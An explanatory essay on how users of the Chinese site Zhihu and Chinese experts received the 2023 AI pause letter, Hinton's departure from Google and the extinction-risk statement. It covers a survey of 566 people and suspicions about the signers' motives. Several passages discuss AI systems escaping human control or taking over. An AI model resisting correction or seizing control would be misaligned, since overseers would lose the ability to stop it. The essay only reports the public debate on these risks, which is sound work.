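# How Zhihu users received the 2023 AI pause letter, Hinton's warnings and the extinction-risk statement

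## The three warnings of 2023 and the Zhihu platform

In the spring of 2023 researchers and company executives, most of them in North America, issued three public warnings about artificial intelligence. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google and wished to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement whose signers ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

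The warnings reached China while its own companies were rushing to build large models (大模型), the usual Chinese term for systems such as GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released in mid-March. Many users of Zhihu (知乎), China's largest question-and-answer site, work in technology or study it, so the site is a good place to look for the reaction of educated Chinese readers. They could take the danger as real or side with the researchers who doubted it. They could also suspect the signers of wanting to hold back business rivals, or China.

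### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check them. The letter argued that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. The dangers it listed included propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might one day replace people, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

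The pause proposed in the open letter was narrower than its reputation suggested. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. It said that only a "very small pool of actors" could train systems of the size in question. The institute proposed the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of a system's power, but the letter set no threshold. The institute also responded to fears that a pause would let other countries catch up, saying that six months was too short for that.

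The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofit groups. The other signers first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the signers' motives, the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication. The public came to know only a few of the signers, chiefly Elon Musk and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, and tended to treat the rest as a single block of supporters.

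On the day of release, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers. They included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Musk, who was then setting up his own AI company. Bengio was the most eminent scientist among them. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and with Yann LeCun of Meta, who refused to sign. The first list included no staff from OpenAI or from Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI employees.

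Some names on that list were also false. Someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added people who had never signed, whose names the institute then had to remove. The count still rose quickly. Secrss, a Chinese site for information-security news, reported 1,344 signatures shortly after publication. Its article opened with Musk's name, ahead of Bengio's, and reproduced the full English text. The Guardian (2023) reported that by September more than 30,000 people had signed and the laboratories had not paused.

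The most prominent Chinese signer was Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation who directs an AI ethics centre there and belongs to a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics. In an interview with Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* on 12 May, he defended the pause as time to prepare for risks that companies were neglecting. Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race* describes a group of AI specialists from the mainland and Hong Kong who joined the call because they thought progress "too fast". Zeng and his colleagues also surveyed 566 people across China online about the proposal and published the results as the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), but they did not draw respondents specifically from Zhihu.

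### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He was 75, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and had worked at Google for more than a decade. Google had paid 44 million dollars for the firm he founded with two of his students, according to TechNews, a Taiwanese technology site. One of those students, Ilya Sutskever, later became chief scientist of OpenAI and was helping to build the systems Hinton warned about.

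The news broke in a *New York Times* article by Cade Metz, which is excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people respond to writing about AI. Hinton told Metz that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He saw no easy way to keep "bad actors" from misusing the technology, and he worried about false information and lost jobs. He also feared that later systems could threaten humanity, because they often learn unexpected behaviour from enormous amounts of data. He had once thought that prospect was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did.

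Metz's article gave some readers the impression that Hinton had resigned to attack Google. Hinton corrected this on Twitter the same day. "I left so that I could talk about the dangers of AI", he wrote, without having to consider how his words would affect Google, which in his view had "acted very responsibly". Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

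The correction matters for understanding reactions to the event, because quitting in protest at one's company is different from retiring and then speaking freely. The protest version is simpler, and it spread easily. When Shen interviewed Zeng Yi eleven days later, she asked him about the warning Hinton had issued "by resigning" (用离职).

### The extinction statement

The third warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It did not request a pause or list any measures. The organisation explains that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let them do so together and show how many shared that concern.

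The statement's brevity also made it easy for company heads to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all did, as did Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever. Two months earlier, the first list of signatories to the pause letter had included no staff from OpenAI or Anthropic. A reader in Beijing or Shanghai who had dismissed that letter as the work of outsiders and competitors could now see that the leading developers had signed a warning themselves. Their signatures could make the warning seem either more credible or more suspect.

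Several signers worked in China. Zeng Yi signed again, and the list also includes Ya-Qin Zhang, dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Xianyuan Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua; Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute; and Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the Taiwanese electronics maker HTC. These names come from the list as of January 2026, and some of them may have joined after the first day. Early on, a commenter on *AI Safety in China* (2023), a two-part post on the forum LessWrong, pointed to "some big names from China" among the signers and asked whether the Chinese establishment might be more open to the subject than the post suggested.

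### How Zhihu works and who uses it

Zhihu opened in January 2011, and Western writers often compare it with the American site Quora. Users ask and answer questions, and readers vote answers up or down and comment on them. Topic pages gather the questions on one subject. Users can also publish standalone articles and short posts, so a debate about a news event may spread beyond a single question.

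Zhihu had 220 million registered users and more than 130 million answers by 2019, according to *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021). *Deconstruction of the discourse authority of scientists in Chinese online science communication*, a study of Zhihu debates about genetically modified food, gives 220 million as the number of daily users, but this appears to be the registered total. Paying members averaged 14.5 million a month in 2023, up from 9.8 million in 2022, according to Moomoo's *Zhihu* summary of the company's annual report.

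Zhihu's users differ greatly from the Chinese population as a whole. About 80 per cent hold at least a bachelor's degree, according to a figure cited in *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages* (Li, 2026), and Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe most of them as technology professionals, computer science students and other highly educated people. Men make up 53 per cent of users and women 33 per cent, with the rest unknown. A thread on the pause letter would therefore have drawn many people with a professional stake in large models, and some who could judge the technical claims.

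Mao and Shi-Kupfer also looked at who writes about AI ethics on Zhihu. They searched for posts up to the end of 2020 and analysed 124 questions with three answers each. Members of the general public wrote 65 per cent of the posts, people with a stated industry background 16 per cent and academics 14 per cent. Media and government accounts were almost absent. On public accounts of the messaging service WeChat, by contrast, researchers in AI ethics and governance wrote nearly half of the articles. The Zhihu figures depend on what users reveal about themselves, and most reveal little, so the "general public" probably includes quite a few engineers.

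Zhihu readers expect posts to be substantial and well argued, as Li notes, whereas a line or two is enough on the microblogging service Weibo. Posts are mostly text. Few users give their real names, but many state a profession or field, which gives their answers authority on technical questions. These customs help people who are simply uneasy about AI less than those who can explain in a thousand characters how a language model works and why it could or could not escape control.

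Shorter reactions go into the comments. Li collected 228 Zhihu threads from the winter of 2022–23 about a new variant of the coronavirus, with 12,894 comments, or about 57 per thread. More than 98 per cent of the comments had fewer than 150 characters. A researcher who reads only the leading answers to a question will miss most of the people who took part. Votes are also a poor measure of how many people hold a view, because answers posted in the first hours have longer to collect them and prominent answers get more readers.

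Li's main finding was that the share of negative comments rose with how frightening the opening post was, up to a point, and then fell. If the same held for AI, the most dramatic warnings of extinction would not necessarily have produced the most distressed threads. But the users Li studied were discussing a disease that they and their families could catch that month, and people may react quite differently to a distant danger from AI.

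Mao and Shi-Kupfer also found that Zhihu users seldom cited foreign sources on AI ethics, which matters here because all three warnings were in English. Users more often referred to science fiction such as *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, mostly when they wrote about AI as a threat to humanity. WeChat authors knew the foreign debate better.

Zhihu is also moderated, and China's internet is censored. An account requires a mobile phone number, according to *Zhihu*, a page by the volunteer web archivists at Archive Team. Users could still post anonymously in the spring of 2023, but the company withdrew that option in July, so people who answered in those months had somewhat more cover than those who answered later. On Chinese platforms in general, according to Mao and Shi-Kupfer, the authorities combine censorship with open propaganda and covert efforts to steer opinion, some of them by paid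 commentators. Earlier researchers had found that social media posts about AI largely followed the state media's emphasis on economic benefit. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found a wide range of ethical worries, so the subject was clearly open to discussion. Still, a view may be missing from a thread as easily because of a moderator's decision as because of users' indifference.

### The threads on the three events

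The size of the Zhihu discussion in 2023 is unknown. Web searches for questions about the pause letter and Hinton's departure return no pages from zhihu.com, so those threads have not been read, and their titles, dates, view counts and numbers of answers are unknown. Threads on the extinction statement have not been searched for, so it is unclear whether any exist.

Archived copies do not easily solve this problem, because Zhihu has blocked the Wayback Machine, the public web archive that internet historians usually use, since about September 2022, and Archive Team lists the site as not yet saved. Even a reader who logs in today would see each thread as it is now, after three years of edits, deletions and further votes.

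Translations do not fill the gap either. *AI Safety in China* is one person's account of the field and quotes no Zhihu users. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI into English, may have a translation of the threads in its full archive, but a web search found none.

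## Whether the danger is real: concern and scepticism

### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Shen pointed out in *Wenhui Bao* that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award had split over the pause letter, with Bengio signing it, LeCun openly opposing it and Hinton keeping silent. By May Hinton had spoken out too, and his fears went beyond Bengio's.

Hinton's argument starts from a difference between computers and brains. A neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the numbers copies the learning. People must teach one another through speech, writing and practice. uSMART Securities, a Hong Kong broker, published his illustration in Chinese, in which 1,000 digital systems are exact clones and when one learns to do something, the others can do it at once. Such a group can gather far more knowledge than any single living creature, and Hinton said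 this was why GPT-4 knew so much more than any one person.

A system that knows more than people do is a threat only if it can act on that knowledge in ways that people do not want and cannot stop. For this part of his argument, Hinton relied partly on the unexpected behaviour of large systems and partly on the lack of a remedy. Shen quoted him as saying that people at least know cutting carbon emissions will help with climate change, whereas with AI they do not know where to begin. At an *MIT Technology Review* event on 3 May, he called the risk serious and fairly close, but said it was naive to think AI development could be stopped. It was therefore a mistake to read his departure from Google as support for the pause letter.

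Bengio had more modest reasons for signing. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he had signed to alert the public. He argued that companies were speeding up at the expense of ethics and the precautionary principle, the rule of holding back when the harm may be grave and the evidence is incomplete. Systems could now trick people into believing they were talking to another human, and governments needed time to understand these systems and build national and international protections. The speed of progress had surprised him, and he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. His argument works even if GPT-4 itself is harmless, because it requires only that development has outrun understanding. In May, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* listed Bengio alongside LeCun as someone who did not quite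 agree with Hinton.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to the premise. The Future of Life Institute had argued that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, but LeCun doubts that language models lead to such intelligence. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in late 2025 that he considers them overrated and headed for a technological dead end. If he is right, banning the training of models stronger than GPT-4 would delay useful products without protecting anyone from an AI takeover, since more of the same method would only produce more fluent text.

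LeCun's second argument is about what AI is for. Hinton had said that releasing large models for anyone to download was as harmful as doing the same with the atomic bomb. In TMTPost's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*, LeCun replied that a bomb exists to kill people and AI exists to make them smarter. This argument is weaker than his first, because people can use a tool in ways its makers never intended, and loss of control would by definition mean AI doing something its makers did not want.

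In November 2023, Hinton, LeCun, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and Max Tegmark had a public row about AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, reduced it to two issues: whether deep learning understands anything, and how to regulate AI. The first is partly a disagreement about what "understand" means, which no experiment will settle. Researchers can test how well models handle unfamiliar tasks, and on that evidence LeCun's position has weakened, because models have become far more capable since GPT-4. Greater capability does not show that people will lose control, because that depends on whether methods for directing and checking the systems improve as quickly.

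Neither Hinton nor LeCun had changed his position by the start of 2026. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hinton put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. LeCun still thought that the technology behind the alarm was a dead end. In an interview at a 2025 conference, published by TMTPost as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton proposed a remedy, which was to give AI something like a mother's care for her child.

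### Chinese experts

Zeng Yi, the best-known Chinese signer of the pause letter, agreed with much of what the sceptics said about language models. He told Shen that current AI is an information-processing tool that only looks intelligent. If a user types "I am unhappy" and the model responds with a question about how to cheer the user up, it seems to grasp an emotion, but in Zeng's view it has only linked one piece of text to another. He argued that because the model has no concept of "I", it cannot tell itself from others, put itself in someone else's place or feel empathy.

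Zeng still wanted a pause. He said large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to build them while hardly anyone explained how to guard against the harm. He worried about convincing fakes that destroy trust, and about people handing decisions to a machine that cannot bear responsibility for them. On this view, AI's lack of understanding makes it more dangerous in some jobs, because people trust it with work that requires understanding. He thought six months was too short to solve these problems but better than no preparation at all. He ranked the threat alongside climate change and said it might be more urgent.

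Two other experts in the same issue of the newspaper were calmer. Liang Zheng, deputy head of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, compared intelligence to a sphere. He said AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, covered an area the size of a pinpoint, and large models covered the surface, but the core was still far away. He also compared AI to the car, saying manufacturers fitted brakes before they sold cars in large numbers and were still adding safety features such as airbags more than a century after cars were invented. Liang conceded that AI was moving unusually fast, but he thought governments were responding in good time and pointed to the draft rules on generative AI that China had published on 11 April.

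The comparison with cars assumes that failures come one at a time and leave people able to make repairs. Hinton fears a failure that would leave people unable to make them, so Liang's history of successful repairs is a weak reply to him. It is a better reply to Zeng, because most of the dangers Zeng raises are ones people could repair.

Zhang Weiqiang headed AI governance research at RealAI, a Tsinghua spin-off that tests AI systems for security flaws. He said that a model talking nonsense is a sign of a technical defect, not self-awareness. But he also said that even a model's developers cannot predict its output exactly, which was one of the pause letter's main complaints. RealAI had recently made an image-analysis model from Meta fail by feeding it a few adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a system.

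Shen played the danger down. She told readers that a close reading of the letter showed that its signers were worried about the meaning of human life and about social relations, not about machines overtaking people. But the questions she quoted from the letter included whether to build non-human minds that might surpass and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

Some Chinese signers did fear smarter machines. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes one of them, Cai, as saying that "we only have a couple of years". He said people could not simply pray that a stronger AI would keep its compassion for them, because it had learned from human language and might also inherit humanity's bad side. Another signer, Zhang, supported the call for safety but did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate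 dean at the University of Hong Kong, talked mainly about homework and assessment, and said the university would ask students not to use ChatGPT for a semester. Signing the letter is therefore poor evidence that a person believed humans could lose control of AI.

Doubts about language models are also common among leading Chinese scientists. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, draws on their public statements and on government announcements. The complaints include cost, unreliable output and weak reasoning. China invests in language models but also pursues other routes to general AI, some of which imitate the brain. Those who favour the other routes share LeCun's low opinion of language models but still expect machines to reach general intelligence, so their doubts offer no lasting reassurance to anyone who fears general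 AI.

### The survey of 566 people

Zeng and three colleagues had collected 566 anonymous responses by 4 April 2023, within a week of the letter. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence reported the answers as percentages, so readers can calculate how many people gave each answer.

| Position on the pause | Share | People (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
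| Pause research on all large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for in the report | 6.88% | 39 |

These figures measure support for a pause, not belief in a danger, and a person may think AI dangerous but still expect a pause to fail. Among those who opposed the pause, 82.66 per cent wanted compulsory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in social services, compared with 90.81 per cent of all respondents. It was easy to agree, because the question named no specific rule or downside. Most respondents were also optimistic, with 84.1 per cent expecting large models to benefit them personally and 86.04 per cent expecting a benefit to society.

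Respondents also explained their choices in their own words. Supporters of a pause wrote that nobody could see inside the models, that people might misuse them or lose control of them, and that regulators had no effective methods yet. They also mentioned unemployment. Some asked what would happen if a model became conscious, and feared that AI would enslave humanity or destroy the world. Others were afraid because the dangers were unknown.

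Opponents and doubters wrote that the benefits outweighed the harm, that China could develop AI and govern it at the same time, or that nobody would really stop. Some called the pause "just a show". Others shared LeCun's view that large models are overrated and do not lead to real intelligence, so they considered the worries meaningless. The report does not show how many people gave each reason. It gives a share for only one, the view that large models are dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, and that share, 0.15 per cent, would be less than one person.

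Over 24 per cent of respondents who worked on AI supported the pause on systems beyond GPT-4, close to the overall figure. Respondents from psychology, medicine and the humanities were more supportive of a pause and more worried about society.

The report first says that people who worked on large models made up 45.71 per cent of the opponents of a pause, and later that 45.71 per cent of people who worked on large models opposed it. The second version is more likely to be right, because there were 173 opponents and no whole number of people is 45.71 per cent of 173. In a group of 70, however, 32 people are 45.71 per cent and 57 are 81.43 per cent, which is the share of those who worked on large models that wanted compulsory rules. The group may therefore have had as few as 70 members, too few for fine comparisons between fields.

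The larger difficulty is that the researchers do not explain how they found respondents. More than 92 per cent already knew about large models and 85 per cent had used them, so they may resemble Zhihu's technical readers more than the Chinese public, but nobody has checked. Zeng is himself a signer, so if he and his colleagues recruited through their own contacts, the sample probably leaned towards his view. Yet only a third of respondents wanted any kind of pause. The survey closed almost four weeks before Hinton left Google, so it cannot show whether his warning changed anyone's mind.

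### Zhihu users on AI risk

The 2023 threads were inaccessible, so the best guide to how Zhihu users argue about the dangers of AI is Mao and Shi-Kupfer's analysis of posts up to 2020. Of these posts, 38.7 per cent stressed risks, 19.4 per cent stressed benefits, and 35.5 per cent stressed both or neither in particular. Zhihu users took sides more often than WeChat writers, of whom 27.1 per cent stressed risks and only 7.1 per cent stressed benefits.

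The concerns on Zhihu were often about everyday life. Jobs made up 11.7 per cent of them, ahead of inequality and the loss of human autonomy at 9.4 per cent each. Concerns for humanity made up 9.1 per cent, but this category covered both machines overpowering people and the loss of warmth in human relations, so only part of it was fear of extinction. Such fears were most common before 2018. The least common concern, at 2.3 per cent, was that nobody can understand how AI systems reach their results. The pause letter relied heavily on this argument, which would have seemed strange to most Zhihu users in 2020.

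Users who knew the technology usually answered talk of a takeover by distinguishing weak AI, which performs particular tasks, from strong AI, which would equal or exceed people in general ability. They argued that humans could still decide which way development went. The distinction was easy to apply in 2020, when one program played Go and another recognised faces. But GPT-4 could pass exams, write code and hold a conversation, so a user who gave the same reply in 2023 would have had to explain why it still counted as weak. Liang's sphere and Zeng's remarks about the missing "I" were attempts to do so.

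Another Zhihu user accepted Hinton's forecast but was not afraid of AI, because "what should come is always coming". The user wrote that a civilisation that wanted to last 100,000 years and cross light years would most likely have to move from carbon-based to silicon-based life, since flesh and blood are too fragile. The idea also appears in China outside Zhihu. Gu Jun, a retired sociologist, told Shanghai Daily for an article about the pause letter that humans would create silicon-based life, that this was probably part of natural evolution, and that nothing could stop it. In a note above Shen's article, the editor asked whether humanity would prove to be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence. People who think this way do not fit on either side of the argument between Hinton and LeCun, so a count of "worried" and "sceptical" answers would misclassify them.

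Zhihu users seldom cited foreign sources in these older posts, so reasoning about the technology probably mattered more to them than famous names. But nothing before 2021 resembled Hinton's departure, when a founder of the field announced that he had changed his mind. Technically minded users may have treated his change of mind as evidence in itself.

*Risk Characteristics and Semantic Imagery of Generative AI* (Kuang and Liu, 2024) is the only known study of Zhihu discussion of AI risk after the release of ChatGPT. Kuang and Liu identified the posts' subjects using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words occurring together in many texts. They also used word vectors, which place words close to each other when people use them in similar contexts, and mapped which words appear side by side. The two subjects that stood out were the short-term risks of ChatGPT for the spread of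 information and the long-term risks of AI for human society.

They concluded that users saw AI as a low-harm risk that people take on voluntarily, but were uncertain about it. Someone who sees AI as a thing one chooses to use, like a car or a loan, is unlikely to rank it with nuclear war, which nobody chooses, as the 2023 extinction-risk statement did. But Bengio and Zeng appealed to uncertainty, and these users' own uncertainty may have left them open to a case for caution that didn't mention extinction.

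Users' ways of coping also suggest that they did not favour a pause. Kuang and Liu found two main strategies, learning about AI individually and developing the industry collectively. Zhihu users had long recommended the first. In the posts up to 2020, 28.3 per cent of the recommendations told individuals or humankind to adapt and improve themselves, nearly twice the share that called for laws and standards. One user advised readers to learn some programming to know the enemy.

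The study's abstract does not give the number of posts or their dates, and it does not mention the pause letter, Hinton or the extinction statement. The method shows which words people use together, but a user who mocks the idea of extinction may use many of the same words as one who fears it. "Low-harm" is the researchers' summary of a large body of text, and it could easily hide a minority of badly frightened users. On Weibo, *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) classed 18.4 per cent of opinion on AI and ChatGPT as negative and most of the rest as neutral, but people who write in a neutral tone may hold almost any belief about the danger.

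When Zhihu users did name particular risks, Kuang and Liu found, they concentrated on national security and on their own economic position.

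## Suspicions of commercial and geopolitical motives

People who worry about national security and their own livelihoods have reason to ask who gains from a warning. The commercial suspicion is that the signers wanted to slow rivals, gain publicity or shape regulation in their own favour. The geopolitical suspicion is that the warnings served to keep China behind the United States in AI. No Zhihu answer from 2023 making either charge has come to light. The known versions come from a Chinese contributor to an American forum, the business press and policy researchers.

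Zhihu users were ready to distrust the United States. *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) compared Zhihu with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, from 2011 to 2022 and found that both had become more negative towards America. The newspaper blamed America's social problems on its democracy, but opinions on Zhihu differed considerably from that account.

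Users had also argued about American limits on Chinese technology before. *The Comments of Chinese Zhihu Netizens on the U.S. Sanctions Against Huawei* examines the response to a Zhihu post from May 2020, when the US Department of Commerce renewed its measures against Huawei, and links that response to a wider nationalism that rejects Western dominance. But users who condemned the sanctions, an openly hostile act by a government, did not necessarily see a nonprofit's letter the same way.

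### Lao Mein and the chip controls

The clearest statement of the geopolitical suspicion is Lao Mein's (2023) post on the forum LessWrong, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. In April 2023, some Western readers took China's draft rules on generative AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein thought this naive, and imagined a Chinese scientist telling a friend in the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that a few fringe American scientists want limits on AI "right as they are doing their hardest to cripple our own AI development". The scientist would then have to vouch for the Americans' good faith in a country where, according to Lao Mein, people suffer more for odd ideas than they do in the West.

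"Crippling" referred to export controls. Since October 2022 the US government had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large models. A commenter under the post explained that the controls also covered devices containing such chips and the equipment, materials and software for making the chips. The controls did not cover chatbots, but OpenAI refused to open accounts for people with mainland or Hong Kong phone numbers. Chinese readers therefore needed a foreign number to try GPT-4, the model that the pause letter treated as the limit of what was safe to build.

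Another commenter suggested that Beijing might gladly accept a limit that also bound the Americans. Lao Mein replied that "to tie is to lose" and that China wanted to be years ahead, not at parity.

One reader objected that Lao Mein's post offered "~0 evidence", with no links and nothing from Chinese newspapers. The objection is fair, and the little first-hand evidence in the post does not support the suspicion. When Lao Mein's coworkers heard about AI risk, most found it interesting, said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for work on it, and went back to their tasks. Lao Mein does not report any of them calling it an American trick. The Politburo conversation is a guess about how officials would react, and the coworkers are much closer than officials to Zhihu's users in education and work.

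Other commenters had different experiences. One, who had not lived in China since 2015, had given the magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek* (三联生活周刊) an interview about AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Another had read an early April article in the *National Business Daily* in which Chinese academics discussed the pause letter. In this commenter's summary, the academics argued about whether GPT-4 was anywhere near self-awareness and whether a machine could ever pass the human level. They did not discuss what the signers stood to gain.

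### Who would have gained from a pause

Elon Musk's behaviour is the best evidence for the suspicion of commercial motives. DW's *马斯克：xAI将与推特、特斯拉密切合作* (2023) told Chinese readers that he had announced a new AI company, xAI, on 12 July, three and a half months after the letter. People who had suspected him in March could see this as confirmation.

The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had already called it "really laughable" to say that Musk was trying to slow competitors. Tegmark also said that Musk had not helped to draft the letter. This answers the suspicion that the letter was written for Musk, but it does not explain why he signed it.

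A pause would have helped a newcomer. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, because the institute did not want products withdrawn, but it could not have trained a stronger model. Its rivals could have used the six months to catch up to GPT-4. Musk was only starting to assemble a company, so he would have given up little. But the charge does not fit the letter as a whole, because OpenAI, the market leader, had not signed, and thousands of signatories had no AI company to protect.

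The geopolitical charge fits the letter even less well. The proposed limit applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have stopped the leading American companies first. Lao Mein placed Baidu's recent models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two earlier OpenAI systems. By that estimate, Chinese companies were still far from reaching the limit.

The opposite accusation appeared in India. After several Chinese scientists backed the letter, Das (2023), in *Halting AI*, an article for the news site Firstpost, accused Musk and China of sharing an ulterior motive for wanting a pause. A temporary limit on AI capabilities at the American level helps a country that wants to catch up, but is less attractive to one that wants to overtake, particularly if people there expect the limit to become permanent. Whether people saw the letter as helping China or as an attempt to hold it back therefore depended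 on which of these they thought China wanted.

The chip controls complicate both accusations. The letter would have left the controls in place, so Chinese companies would have had to catch up with worse hardware. In a Fortune newsletter of 11 April, Meyer (2023) doubted that China was a good argument against a pause, because Chinese companies faced both a chip shortage and demanding new draft rules at home.

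Little evidence suggests that Chinese developers saw the letter as an opportunity. In the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's survey of 566 people, those who worked on large models opposed a pause more often than people in other fields. The survey does not support the geopolitical suspicion either, because the only published comment about competition between nations came from supporters of a pause. The complaint that the call was "just a show" was not clearly about profit, since it was followed by a prediction that a six-month pause would change nothing.

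### Hinton and the company heads

Readers had less reason to suspect Hinton's motives, because he had already left Google. He also praised the company, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reports that he thought his praise would be "much more credible" once he no longer worked there. Hinton asked for no rule that would have helped Google against OpenAI or held back China, though a determined sceptic could still call his praise a favour to his old employer.

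The extinction statement was different because its signatories included the heads of companies that were selling or building the technology. Within days, Chinese readers could find accusations that these executives had commercial motives. Bove (2023), in an article on Fortune's Chinese site dated 3 June, reported that some experts thought talk of future extinction did harm when AI was already spreading misinformation and bias. Others went further and accused executives such as Sam Altman of raising extinction to distract from these problems. Bove also noted that executives at OpenAI and Google were asking governments to regulate AI faster.

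A company can gain from warning about extinction, because the warning makes its product sound powerful and may lead to rules that a large firm can afford to follow and a small one cannot. It is plausible that the executives who signed the extinction-risk statement had such motives, but the statement was a weak way to pursue them. It contained no measure that would favour one company over another, and many of its signers were academics. It also did not single out China, and several signers worked there.

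Even a proven motive would not settle whether the danger is real, because an executive may profit from a true warning. Motive matters most when readers have to take someone's word, for instance when the head of a laboratory describes risks in systems that outsiders cannot examine. It matters much less for an argument that anyone can check, such as Hinton's point that digital systems can copy what they learn to one another. The sceptics had interests as well. Yann LeCun worked for Meta, which was building large models and would have had to obey any limits. Readers who dismiss Altman's warnings because of his job would have the same reason to dismiss LeCun's reassurances.

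### National rivalry in Chinese discussion of AI

Chinese internet users were comparing their country with the United States before any of the three warnings appeared. What's on Weibo's *China Tech* describes how many people on Chinese social media asked in early 2023 why ChatGPT had not been developed in China. Lao Mein, asked about Chinese views of AI, summed them up as "Damn it, we're falling behind!" People who think this way may dislike any call to stop, but they are mainly disappointed with Chinese companies and need not believe that Americans are acting in bad faith.

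The largest study of the period is *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2024), published on the website of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance. It covers 114,393 public comments, 40,618 from before the release of ChatGPT and 73,775 from after. The study used topic modelling and then manual coding to examine how people understood what AI is, the strategy behind it and how it is used. After ChatGPT, the comments showed more enthusiasm and higher expectations, but also more fear and more discussion of competition between nations.

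In their introduction, the researchers describe their sources only as "Chinese social platforms", so it is unclear whether any of the comments came from Zhihu. They compare comments from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, so the growing interest in national competition may have had nothing to do with the warnings. The researchers also found the comments contradictory and full of abstract, grand statements. Comments that China must win the AI race do not necessarily show what their writers thought of Bengio's reasons for signing the pause letter.

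More direct evidence about how Chinese writers treat Western warnings comes from a later period. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, analysed 61 mainland sources on four essays about very powerful AI. Duff, a British diplomat, did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. All four essays deal with rivalry between the United States and China:

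| Essay | Authors | Position on rivalry | Chinese sources found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | Leopold Aschenbrenner | The US should keep its lead through a vast state project | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027" | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A forecast of a race between the US and China | more than 20 |
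| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Dario Amodei | The Chinese Communist Party is one of the main threats | more than 20 |

The essays gave Chinese writers strong material for accusing Americans of using AI safety against China, and Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is also a prominent supporter of the chip controls. Yet Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essays' claims. One popular WeChat account called Amodei "gentle and elegant". Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, and most of those did so in passing. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay.

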